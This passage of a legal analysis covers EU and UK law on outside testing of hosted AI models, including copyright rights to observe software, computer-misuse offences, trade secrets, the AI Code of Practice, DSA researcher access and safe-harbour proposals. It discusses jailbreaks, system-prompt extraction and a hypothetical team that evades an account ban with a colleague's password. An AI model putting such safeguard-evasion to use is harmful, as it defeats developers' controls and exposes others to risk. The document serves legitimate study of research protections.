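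The court rejected WPL's argument that it hadn't reverse engineered anything because it had never recreated the source code. It consulted dictionaries and decided that reverse engineering includes studying how a product works from the outside. This weakens the argument that an AI developer's ban on reverse engineering doesn't cover prompting. But one of the dictionary definitions included the phrase "typically with a view to manufacturing a similar product", and SAS's own definition required an aim of copying or improving the product, so someone measuring bias can still argue that the term doesn't cover their work.

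The jury awarded SAS $26,376,635. It also found WPL liable for fraud and unfair trade practices, and North Carolina's unfair trade law tripled the damages to $79,129,905. About half of the original award was for profits SAS had lost by the trial, and the rest was for expected losses. Wilkinson thought anyone harmed by a breach of such a ban would probably lose profits. That is true of a company facing a rival like WPL, but much less true of a company criticised by an academic.

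WPL also argued that the English courts had already settled the dispute. The Fourth Circuit replied that the public policies of North Carolina and the EU were "in clear conflict", and that a North Carolina company shouldn't lose its contractual rights because of a European directive.

SAS then asked the English courts to enforce the American judgment. In December 2018 Mrs Justice Cockerill refused, partly because enforcement would defeat the public policy behind the Software Directive. A British statute of 1980 also bars courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiplied damages. In the US, however, the Fourth Circuit in 2020 upheld an order that stopped WPL from licensing its product to new American customers until it paid the judgment.

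A European university with no property or income in the US would be better placed than WPL, because a developer that won in a US court would probably have to ask a European court to collect the money. A university with an American campus would be more exposed.

### The limits drawn in IBM v. LzLabs

The main recent British case went against the company that had studied the software. The Swiss company LzLabs wanted to sell a product that would let businesses run their IBM mainframe programs without IBM's hardware or software. Its British subsidiary, Winsopia, took out a licence for IBM's software. In March 2025, Mrs Justice O'Farrell ruled that Winsopia had breached the licence by disassembling IBM's code and passing on parts of what it found. She accepted Winsopia's compatibility defence for only a few of its actions.

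The judge's summary of the law in *IBM* still favours testers. She said section 50BA lets a lawful user observe a program's output "in response to a given input" to determine its behaviour, and then build another program with the same functions, but does not let the user access the code and reproduce the owner's expression. She also followed earlier EU authority that courts should read exceptions to copyright narrowly.

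The Court of Appeal refused LzLabs permission to appeal in July 2025. Coulson (2025), in *LZLabs Gmbh & Ors v IBM UK Limited*, called observing, testing and studying "entirely different" from reverse engineering. LzLabs had argued that they were the same, so the right to do one included the right to do the other. LzLabs lost on this distinction, but it helps someone who only sends prompts. An English judge who followed it might hold that a ban on reverse engineering doesn't cover prompting, whereas the Fourth Circuit read the term more broadly.

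*Reverse-engineering and disassembly of IBM mainframe software in breach of software licence* (Armstrong and Sainter, 2025), a law firm summary, concludes that there is no unrestricted right to reverse engineer software in the UK. O'Farrell also ordered the losing side to pay £20 million towards IBM's costs.

Brexit has made it easier for British law to diverge from EU law. EU rulings from before the end of 2020, including *SAS*, bind English courts by default, though the Court of Appeal may depart from them. *Top System* came later, so a judge may consider it but need not follow it. Since the end of 2023, UK courts have stopped applying the general principles of EU law, which makes the exact wording of the British statute more important.

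### Whether a hosted user has a copy

WPL and Winsopia both had the software they studied on their own machines. A user of a hosted model usually has only the interface code that runs in a browser or app. The Court of Justice has not decided whether such a user can rely on Article 5(3) to study the model.

The developer can first argue from the word "copy" that the right belongs only to someone who has a copy of the program. The Court in *SAS* also described the person with the right as someone who "has obtained a copy of a computer program under a licence". The acts listed in the article, such as loading and storing the program, support this argument too, because the developer's server performs them, not the user.

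The developer can add that Article 5(3) is an exception to copyright, which Arnold called "a positive defence to a claim of copyright infringement". A person who copies nothing needs no defence, so a contract that stops them from testing doesn't take one away. The best support for this argument is *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), in which a price-comparison site took flight data from Ryanair's website in breach of its terms. EU law also protects lawful users of databases against some contract terms, but the Court of Justice held that this protection did not apply to a database if neither copyright nor the EU's separate database right covered it. The owner of an unprotected database could therefore impose stricter terms than the owner of a protected one.

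The tester has a good reply on the wording, because Article 5(3) requires a right to *use* a copy and does not mention owning or possessing it. The developer's server holds a copy of the model, and a paying customer has a right to use it remotely. People were already using programs on remote computers through terminals when the EU wrote the first directive in 1991. The introduction to the present directive also refers simply to a person "having a right to use a computer program". Even the article on back-ups describes the user only as someone with "a right to use the computer program", although backing up a program requires having a copy. The drafters may therefore not have chosen their words as carefully as the developer assumes.

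British law can be read either way on whether a tester needs a copy of the program. Section 50BA of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* refers to a "lawful user of a copy", but section 50A defines a lawful user as anyone with a right to use the program. Section 296A, which voids contrary terms, applies wherever a person "has the use of a computer program under an agreement". That describes a ChatGPT customer well, but the section protects testing only "in accordance with section 50BA", which refers to the user of a copy.

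An older version of section 296A would have suited hosted users better. From 1993 until 2003, the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* voided terms that restricted "any device or means to observe, study or test" a program, with no reference to section 50BA. A developer could argue that the 2003 change deliberately narrowed the protection. A tester could answer that the change was meant to match the directive, so it doesn't settle what the directive means.

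The tester's best argument is that excluding hosted software would undermine the purpose of Article 5(3). The CJEU said that the article stops owners from using licences to protect ideas, and Arnold refused to let standard terms defeat it. If hosting ended the right, a company could avoid it by moving the same program from the customer's computer to its own server. It would also be odd if a user who copies the whole program had more freedom to study it than one who copies nothing. The Kluwer Copyright Blog (2012) described Article 5(3) as establishing "a right of the lawful user", and a right is more than a defence to an infringement claim.

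*Top System* somewhat supports this argument, because the Court allowed decompiling under an article that doesn't mention it. But the Belgian office was repairing a program it had lawfully acquired, and the Court didn't have to broaden the meaning of "copy".

Developers would also warn about distillation. WPL adjusted its product until it gave much the same answers as SAS's, and European law protected it. If Article 5(3) covers hosted models, a company that distills Claude by training a rival on its answers could argue that it is doing the same. A court could reply that the article protects observing and testing a program and doesn't cover using its answers as training data. That distinction isn't easy to reconcile with *SAS*, where WPL tested the old product and improved the new one as parts of the same process. A judge worried about distillation might therefore prefer to hold that hosted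 users have no copy, so Article 5(3) doesn't apply to them.

The developer probably has the better argument on the wording alone, and its case is stronger in England because judges there read exceptions narrowly. A tester would have a better chance before the Court of Justice, which in *SAS* gave more weight to the purpose of the right.

### Whether weights are a computer program

Article 5(3) applies only to a "computer program", which the Software Directive doesn't define. The directive covers programs "in any form", including those built into hardware. In *SAS*, the Court of Justice said that the law protects source code and object code because they allow someone to reproduce the program.

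A model's weights meet part of that description, because anyone who has them and some fairly standard software can reproduce the model. In *Comptroller-General of Patents v. Emotional Perception AI* (2024), the English Court of Appeal regarded the weights of a neural network as a computer program because they make a machine process information in a particular way. The Supreme Court later overturned the result and changed the test, but it too treated a neural network as a program. Both rulings concerned what can be patented, so a judge in a copyright case could define "program" differently.

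The opposite argument is that weights are data and the program is the software that reads them. *Sony v. Datel* (2024) gives this some support. Datel sold software that let players cheat in PlayStation Portable games, for example by giving them unlimited use of a speed boost. The software didn't change the games' code, only values that the games stored in the console's memory while running. The Court of Justice held that the directive doesn't protect the content of such values if they don't allow anyone to reproduce the program. Weights, however, stay fixed while the model runs and do allow someone to reproduce it. When LzLabs asked to appeal, O'Farrell pointed out that the *Datel* ruling doesn't bind English courts.

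*Datel* is more useful to a tester accused of jailbreaking. A jailbreak prompt puts text into the model's working memory without changing the code or weights, much as Datel's software did. If a developer argued that jailbreaking infringed its program's copyright and so fell outside Article 5(3), the tester could cite the ruling.

Authorship is a problem too. The European Union directive protects a program only if it is "the author's own intellectual creation", and the author is normally a human being. As in the US, a developer would find it hard to say who wrote numbers that an automated process produced.

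A finding that copyright doesn't protect model weights would help testers in the US, because they would have less to infringe, but it could hurt testers in Europe. If weights aren't a protected program, Article 5(3) may not apply to them, and by the reasoning in *Ryanair* the developer may restrict testing by contract. This could affect even researchers who download a copy of the model, because they often run it with software that somebody else wrote and so may have no program from the developer to study.

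Article 5(3) may protect some testing of a hosted service even if the model's weights are not a program. The developer's employees wrote much of the software around the model, including filters that check prompts and answers, and those filters are programs under any definition. Article 5(3) protects the study of "any element of the program". Someone who tests whether a filter catches dangerous questions in Zulu is studying such an element, but must still show a right to use a copy of the filter.

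### A Californian choice-of-law clause

If Article 5(3) applies, a European user can probably rely on it in a European court even if the terms they accepted are governed by Californian law. SAS's licence specified North Carolina law, but the English courts still held that SAS couldn't enforce the terms that conflicted with the directive.

In *Ingmar v. Eaton Leonard* (2000), a company in California had appointed a British sales agent under a contract governed by Californian law, and then ended the arrangement. An EU directive entitled such agents to compensation or an indemnity. The Court of Justice held that the company could not avoid the directive by choosing the law of a country outside the EU, because the agent had worked in the EU. The Software Directive does not share the purpose of protecting a weaker party, but Article 8 would be of little use if a company could avoid it by choosing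 the law of an American state.

Under the EU's general contract rules, which the UK has kept in a similar form, a business that directs its services at the country where a consumer lives also can't use a choice of foreign law to take away protections that the consumer's own law makes compulsory. A researcher who uses a personal account for paid work might not count as a consumer, and a university with an API contract wouldn't.

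An American court would be much more likely to apply the law chosen in the terms, as the Fourth Circuit did. WPL won in London and lost in North Carolina over the same conduct, so a tester has to consider where the developer can sue. The terms may name a court or require arbitration. A European team could ask a local court to declare the restriction void before an American case begins, but WPL's experience shows that an American judge may disregard that ruling.

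### Steps 1 and 2 for a European team

If the university team in the six-step example worked in Belgium or Britain, accepting the ban on reverse engineering in step 1 would not waive its rights under Article 5(3) or section 50BA. In *SAS*, WPL kept the right even though it had clicked "Yes" to the licence terms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans also do not apply where the law prohibits them. The team would still have to persuade a court that it had a right to use a copy of the model or the surrounding software.

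If that failed, the team could still use Coulson's distinction to argue that sending prompts isn't reverse engineering. That argument wouldn't help against OpenAI's separate ban on unsolicited safety testing, which covers the team's conduct whether or not it counts as reverse engineering. The Court rejected this kind of restriction on the purpose of testing in *SAS*, so the ban's validity depends on whether the right to observe and test software extends to hosted models.

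The team should also open the account in the university's name. According to SCL's *Court of Appeal Judgment in SAS v WPL*, the court thought the licensed customer could be a company, partly because a human being has to operate the program in any case. A university that holds the account can make a similar argument for the researchers who use it, while a colleague's personal account gives the rest of the team no obvious right.

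Article 5(3) sets no limit on the number of prompts in step 2, but it protects only acts that the user is already entitled to perform. If the team pays for an API and stays within its usage limits, it is entitled to send 20,000 prompts, and under *SAS* the developer couldn't object merely because the purpose was a bias audit. If the team runs a script on a consumer website that bans bots, the developer can argue that the team never had a right to use the model in that way. For the same reason, Article 5(3) would not override a rate limit.

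Jailbreak prompts are harder to classify. The team would argue that typing a prompt is the same act whatever it says, so a ban on adversarial prompts restricts only the purpose of that act, while the developer would argue that the account never included a right to get past the safeguards. *SAS* supports the team's argument, but nothing in WPL's licence resembled a safety filter, and a judge might be reluctant to void a term that also keeps other users from obtaining instructions for making a nerve agent.

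## Other legal risks and rights of access in the EU and UK

Even if Article 5(3) covers hosted models, it only stops a developer from using copyright or a contract to prevent observation and testing. Prosecutors could still bring a hacking charge, and the developer could still sue over a trade secret or close the tester's account. Two recent sets of EU rules give some outsiders access to AI systems, but on terms that suit few independent testers.

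### Illegal access in the EU

Article 3 of *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires EU member states to make it a crime to intentionally access all or part of an information system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Access is without right if neither the system's owner nor national law permits it. The directive binds every member state except Denmark, but it sets only minimum rules, so national offences can be wider.

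According to its introduction, people should not face criminal liability when a breach of a user policy or terms of service is the only reason for calling their access unauthorised. The US Supreme Court moved towards a similar position eight years later in *Van Buren*, though it left open whether a contract can make access unauthorised. The introduction only guides judges in interpreting the articles, but it gives a tester with a valid account a good argument against a prosecutor who relies on OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing.

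A login is clearly a security measure. Whether a guardrail is one is less certain, for much the same reasons that the US Register of Copyrights doubted that guardrails were access controls. A prosecutor would reply that the directive covers access to any part of a system, and that a filter can protect one part from people who are allowed to use the rest.

A good motive may give little protection, as a German case shows. A freelance programmer investigating a fault for a customer of the software company Modern Solution found a database password stored in readable form in the company's program. He used it and discovered that the database held other businesses' customer data. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined him €3,000, even though the password had been easy to find.

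Another article in the European Union directive covers anyone who intentionally and without right seriously hinders a system by inputting or transmitting data. An example is flooding a server with traffic to crash it. A team that sends 20,000 prompts within its paid limits does not seriously hinder the service or intend to.

### Unauthorised access in the UK

British law is stricter because access can be an offence even without a security measure. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control that kind of access or has consent from someone who is.

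The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, read this broadly in the *Allison* extradition case in 1999. An American Express employee had permission to open only the customer accounts assigned to her, but her login let her see the others too, and she passed their details to people who forged cards. The Lords held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. A developer could therefore argue that consent to chat with a model does not cover reading its system prompt.

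A bias audit would be harder to call unauthorised, because the tester reads only answers that any customer may request. In *DPP v Bignell*, a court held that police officers who used the police computer for private reasons had not broken the Act. Two years later, in *Allison*, the Lords criticised the reasoning in *Bignell* but not the outcome. English law therefore has some room for the distinction between misusing access and not having it, which decided *Van Buren*, but English courts have applied it less firmly.

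Good intentions are not a defence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated to victims of the 2004 tsunami through a website, then worried that it was a scam. He typed a few extra characters into the address to see whether the site was secure. A London court convicted him in 2005 and fined him £400. According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, a recent bill attached public interest defences to several new offences, but the 1990 Act still has none for security professionals.

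The Act gives companies no right to sue for damages, so in this respect a British tester is safer than an American one. But a developer can bring a private prosecution in England, so it wouldn't necessarily have to persuade the police to act.

### Defences for security research

British campaigners have sought a research defence since January 2020. According to Computer Weekly, the CyberUp coalition found later that year that 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs. CyberUp campaigns to change the law, and its figure measures worry rather than prosecutions.

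In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* page. In February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause requiring a review, within twelve months, of whether such a defence was needed (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). CyberUp reported that MPs withdrew the proposals after assurances from ministers. The King's Speech in May announced plans to amend the Act.

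Those plans would do little for AI testers. Citing unnamed people briefed on the proposals, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Only about 300 people, about 0.4% of the sector's workforce, held the accreditation the defence would require. The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal, so the final version could be wider.

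Belgium and Portugal already have defences. Belgium's took effect in 2023 and is now part of a 2024 cybersecurity law. Portugal added one to its cybercrime law in December 2025.

| | Belgium | Portugal | UK proposal, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Finding and verifying a vulnerability | Finding a vulnerability that the researcher did not create | Scanning internet-facing systems |
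| Who may rely on it | People with no intent to defraud or cause harm | People who seek to improve security and no gain beyond normal pay | British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council |
| Main limits | Only necessary and proportionate steps | No disruption, malware, phishing or password theft | Stop on finding a vulnerability; do the work personally |

In Belgium, the researcher must also send a first notice to the organisation and the national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours of discovering the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. The researcher needs the authority's agreement to publish the flaw. In Portugal, the researcher must report the flaw immediately and, within ten days of the repair, delete any data obtained.

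These rules suit someone who finds an unsecured database. Like the US Justice Department's charging policy, they almost certainly don't cover a study of hiring bias, because EU cybersecurity law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak that produces instructions for making a poison is harder to classify, because the flaw is exploitable but the danger is to people outside the computer system. A court would have to decide whether such a flaw counts as a security flaw.

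Germany has been slower to act. In *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) list criminal, trade secret and copyright law among the fields that affect people who look for security flaws. *Zeit zu handeln*, from their organisation, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (German informatics society), called for changes to the law and better treatment of volunteer researchers. British industry representatives nevertheless told The Record that Germany's rules were less restrictive than Britain's. The Modern Solution fine suggests that testers shouldn't rely much on that comparison.

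In Britain, the research defence is planned but not yet law. The CyberUp Campaign said in *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* that it expected the reform in a forthcoming National Security Bill. The same package includes Cybercrime Risk Orders, which could restrict what suspects do before there is enough evidence to prosecute them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* that a police chief expects those orders in late 2027 or early 2028. A British researcher planning a study now should assume that the 1990 Act will apply without a research defence.

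### Testing for child abuse imagery

Making an indecent image of a child is a crime in the UK, and the offence covers realistic computer-generated images. Someone who tests an image generator's safeguards by asking for such an image may therefore commit the offence if the safeguards fail, even if the terms of service allow the test.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test AI models. They could check a model's safeguards against child abuse imagery, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government planned to have experts design the testing conditions, including measures to prevent illegal material from leaking and to protect testers' wellbeing.

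Under the scheme, ministers would choose the testers and set those conditions, so a university team could not declare itself authorised. The scheme addresses criminal liability, not access, so a charity with the government's permission to test a hosted model might still need the developer's permission to open an account.

For hazardous testing, this model has one advantage over the developers' own terms, because a public authority would choose the testers. It would make little sense for a bias audit, which creates nothing illegal.

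### Trade secrets

Article 3 of the European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive expressly permits acquiring a trade secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product available to the public. It also permits this for a product lawfully in the researcher's possession, provided that the researcher is "free from any legally valid duty to limit the acquisition" of the secret.

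On a literal reading, a contract can therefore restrict the study of a prototype on loan but not of something on general sale. German law supports this reading by listing the two cases separately. The directive's introduction is more helpful to developers, because under it reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is lawful unless the parties have agreed otherwise, though the law can limit such agreements. A developer could also object that it offers the public a service, not a "product or object".

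The last section's argument about copies also affects whether a ban on observing and testing hosted models creates a "legally valid" duty under this directive. If Article 5(3) of the Software Directive covers those models, the ban is void and can't create such a duty. If Article 5(3) doesn't cover them, the developer may be able to use the ban to make its trade secret claim.

Member states may protect trade secrets more strongly than the directive requires, but they must respect the list of lawful means in Article 3. Litigation will still differ between countries. Dubey (2026) compares the rules in Germany, France and Italy and argues that national procedures continue to diverge.

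European law also protects publication more than American law does. The directive protects people who disclose a secret while exercising freedom of expression, or who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The immunity in the American statute doesn't cover publication. If a system prompt told a chatbot to rank women below men, a European team would have a good case for publishing that instruction, but a much weaker case for publishing the rest of the prompt, such as pages about how to format tables.

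Britain implemented the directive through regulations in 2018 but largely left what is unlawful to its older law on breach of confidence. In *Mars v Teknowledge* (1999), a company had bought a coin-checking machine made by Mars and defeated its encryption to learn how it worked. Mr Justice Jacob held that the encryption did not put the buyer under a duty of confidence, although Mars won on copyright and database right. A tester could argue that a model's refusal to reveal its instructions doesn't create a duty of confidence either. But the tester has accepted a contract, whereas the buyer in *Mars* got the machine on the open market.

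### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers large enough to affect the public across the EU. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet this requirement. Its Safety and Security chapter includes a promise that many independent testers would want.

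Companies that sign the chapter must normally use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They are exempt if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. After release, they must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators.

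The company then promises not to retaliate against the evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. Closing an account in revenge for a critical paper would surely be technical retaliation. In return, the evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately misuse confidential user data
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
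- use their findings to threaten anyone

They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is a much stronger right to publish than METR had for its first report on Anthropic.

It is unclear who counts as an evaluator. The promise appears beside the duty to provide access, and the company selects who gets that access, so a team that signs up for an ordinary account and starts jailbreaking is probably not covered. A broader reading would protect any independent evaluator who meets the conditions. This would fit the aim of learning about risks after release, but it would make the selection criteria largely redundant.

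The subject matter is limited too. The chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which could include discrimination. But a developer might not treat a hiring-bias study as part of its systemic-risk work.

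OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and other companies signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaching the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaching the Code is not itself grounds for a fine, but a signatory that ignores the Code will find it harder to show that it has obeyed the Act.

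If a company refuses a researcher access, the researcher has no obvious claim under the Code. The Commission has stronger powers, because the Act lets it evaluate a model, demand access and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. An academic appointed as an expert could get access without the developer's approval, but would be working for the Commission.

### Researcher access to ChatGPT

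The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services in the EU, gives researchers rights they can use more directly. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). According to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the first AI chatbot to be designated, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply.

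The designation's duties, including data access, apply only to ChatGPT's search function, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI counts 159.1 million EU users of that function. An answer that the model writes without searching the web may therefore fall outside Article 40, even though the user sees both kinds of answer in the same window. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission to settle many such questions only as it supervises the service.

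Article 40 gives researchers two routes. Under the first, a researcher attached to a research organisation applies to the national regulator, which for OpenAI would be Ireland's. The applicant must be independent of commercial interests, disclose how the research is funded, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or how the company addresses them. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data, though the company can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.

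A team could use this route to ask how often ChatGPT's search answers cite particular news outlets, or what OpenAI's own tests found about discrimination in those answers. The team could learn more this way than it could from outside. But this is a right to data, and it doesn't clearly require OpenAI to generate 20,000 new answers or let a researcher jailbreak the model to obtain them.

The second route lets qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, collect data that is publicly accessible on the service. This is very useful on a social network, where posts are public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, partly because X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

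A chatbot has much less public data, because only the person who asked sees each answer unless they share it. OpenAI could argue that an answer that doesn't yet exist isn't accessible to anyone. Researchers would have to reply that a service open to the whole public makes its answers public too. OpenAI's argument seems more natural, so the X decision is a helpful precedent against contractual bans but probably doesn't cover the prompting that most testers do.

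### Challenging an account closure

European consumers have some protection against arbitrary account closure. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include those that let a business end a contract at its own discretion when the consumer can't, or end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has similar rules.

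Anthropic's right to close an account on suspicion alone would be an obvious term for a consumer to challenge. Anthropic's best defence would be safety, because a company has serious grounds to act at once if it suspects someone of seeking help with a weapon. A consumer would have a better case if they were banned for asking repetitive but harmless questions, especially if the company kept the fee for the unused part of their subscription.

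The main obstacle for researchers is that the EU directive covers only consumers, defined as people acting outside their trade, business or profession. This excludes universities and probably academics who use a personal account for work. It might also have excluded Southen, who investigated Midjourney as a working artist.

German law goes further, since courts there can also review standard terms between businesses. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice struck down Facebook's terms on removing posts and blocking accounts because they did not guarantee that users would be told in advance of a planned suspension, given reasons and allowed to respond. The ruling left Facebook free to set rules stricter than the criminal law, so a banned tester who relied on it might get a hearing but still lose the account.

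The DSA supports a similar argument for ChatGPT's search function. It requires online services to apply their restrictions on users' content objectively and proportionately, with regard to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. A team could argue that OpenAI must weigh the value of the team's research before banning it for its prompts. This argument is more promising for a university than one based on consumer law, though again it applies to only part of the product.

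### Steps 3 to 5 in Belgium or Britain

In step 3, the team obtains part of the system prompt while its account is still valid. A Belgian prosecutor would struggle to show that a conversation with a chatbot infringed a security measure. A British prosecutor would not need to show that and could cite *Allison*, but would have to prove that the team knew it had no permission to see the text. A few lines that appear in reply to an ordinary question prove very little about what the team knew. The evidence would be much stronger if the team had tried a long series of jailbreaks after the model returned a reply that its instructions were confidential.

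The Belgian team also has the better trade secret defence, because it tested something available to the public. A British team would rely on *Mars* for this defence.

When the developer closes the account in step 4, the team should first ask for reasons and appeal. If it works in the EU and was studying ChatGPT's search answers, it can also apply to the Irish regulator for access to data. Neither the appeal nor the application will quickly replace the missing answers. The Code's promise against retaliation doesn't help in this example, because the developer hasn't selected the team as an evaluator.

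Step 5 carries the most legal risk in Europe, as it does in the US. In Britain, the team needs consent from someone entitled to control access. The colleague whose password it borrows controls only an account, so that colleague's consent isn't enough. If the developer has clearly banned the team itself and not just one login, the team knows it lacks consent, and its academic purpose won't excuse it. The colleague could also be charged for helping.

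In Belgium the team could argue that logging in with a valid password infringes no security measure and that only the terms of service prohibit the testing. That argument is weaker if the developer has banned the team members personally, because it has then used its login system to keep them out. The Belgian research defence is unlikely to help if the team was counting biased answers, since it found no vulnerability to report.

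## Protections written for AI researchers

Even if a US court accepted every fair-use argument, the university team would still have no account and might be in breach of contract. Some researchers therefore want protection written specifically for people who test AI. They usually ask for a safe harbour, which could be a company's promise or a statute.

### The 2024 proposal

In the same paper that surveyed companies' policies, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make two promises and drafted the wording. The first is a legal safe harbour. The company would promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. The draft mentions three kinds of claim:

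- **Section 1201:** the company gives up any claim that the researcher circumvented an access control.
- **Computer misuse:** the company treats the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws.
- **Contract:** the company waives any terms that would forbid the research, but only for that research.

The draft doesn't name copyright or trade secrets, but the general promise not to bring "any legal action" would cover both.

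Longpre and colleagues say this promise protects researchers only from civil liability, because a company can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. But the promise may also weaken most hacking prosecutions, because a person who has the owner's permission isn't accessing a computer without authorisation. It wouldn't help someone whose test produces illegal images, and the paper asks governments to deal with that problem.

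The second promise, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers and would reinstate any accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the findings might hurt its interests. The paper suggests reviewing users in advance or after a suspension to tell researchers from attackers.

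Under advance review, universities, nonprofits or a public body would decide who gets access. The paper suggests starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing power and other resources with researchers. Each reviewing organisation would have its own traceable API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The paper acknowledges that a company might accept only a few partners or exclude its critics.

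Under the other option, a suspended researcher could appeal, and the company would publish its criteria and the outcomes. Ideally, outsiders would review the decisions. This option is more open to someone like Southen, the artist banned by Midjourney, who had no university to vouch for him. But a team that loses its account halfway through a study has to wait for the appeal, and the model may change in the meantime.

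Both promises would cover research into any flaw, including any output that the company's usage policy forbids. A hiring-bias audit would therefore qualify, although the Justice Department's policy on security research probably leaves it out. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

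### How to report a flaw

In return, the researcher would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop testing, tell the company and delete every copy. These rules come from software security, where developers usually get time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

AI research has no settled equivalent. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues warned in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that researchers who don't know when or how to report a flaw may keep it to themselves. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept more than security flaws, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Sharing reports would help because a jailbreak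 that works on one company's model often works on others.

The 90-day wait makes sense for a jailbreak that yields weapon instructions, but much less sense for a bias audit. Attackers can't use the finding that a chatbot prefers male applicants, and the company may have no quick fix to make. If the company replaces the model after 60 days, it can dismiss the study as a description of an old product. A sensible rule would set the length of the delay by how dangerous it is to publish the finding.

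### What developers have promised

In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues found no major developer that comprehensively protected outside testing. The partial protections they described and Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop reported it in early 2026, differ in what they cover.

| Developer | Research covered | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Security flaws, "model issues research" and, in some cases, academic research on model safety | Unclear which activities qualify |
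| Anthropic (2025–26) | Tests to find a reportable vulnerability; a separate bounty for powerful new jailbreaks in high-risk subjects | Only the steps needed to prove the flaw; coordination with Anthropic before publication |
| Cohere (2025) | Stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API | Responsible disclosure; no explicit legal promise |
| Meta (2025) | Ordinary security flaws | Meta alone decides who acted in good faith |

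OpenAI's earlier promise of protection is harder to rely on now that its usage policies ban unsolicited safety testing. A researcher would need written confirmation that the promise still applies.

Anthropic's policy suits someone who has found a single security hole. It limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove that the hole exists, but a bias audit needs thousands of prompts to measure how often a model gives biased answers. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

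In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the broadest model policy, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which its customers can adopt for AI systems they own or control. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

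According to HackerOne's guidance, the policy covers security flaws, unintended outputs and attempts to bypass safeguards. A company shouldn't decide by itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

HackerOne's AI safe harbour would address most of the legal threats the university team faces, but only if the developer adopts it. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer but may not have adopted it. Adopting it also doesn't change the scope of a company's programme, so a company could display the badge and still exclude its main chatbot. Neither the announcement nor the guidance includes a promise to keep a researcher's account open.

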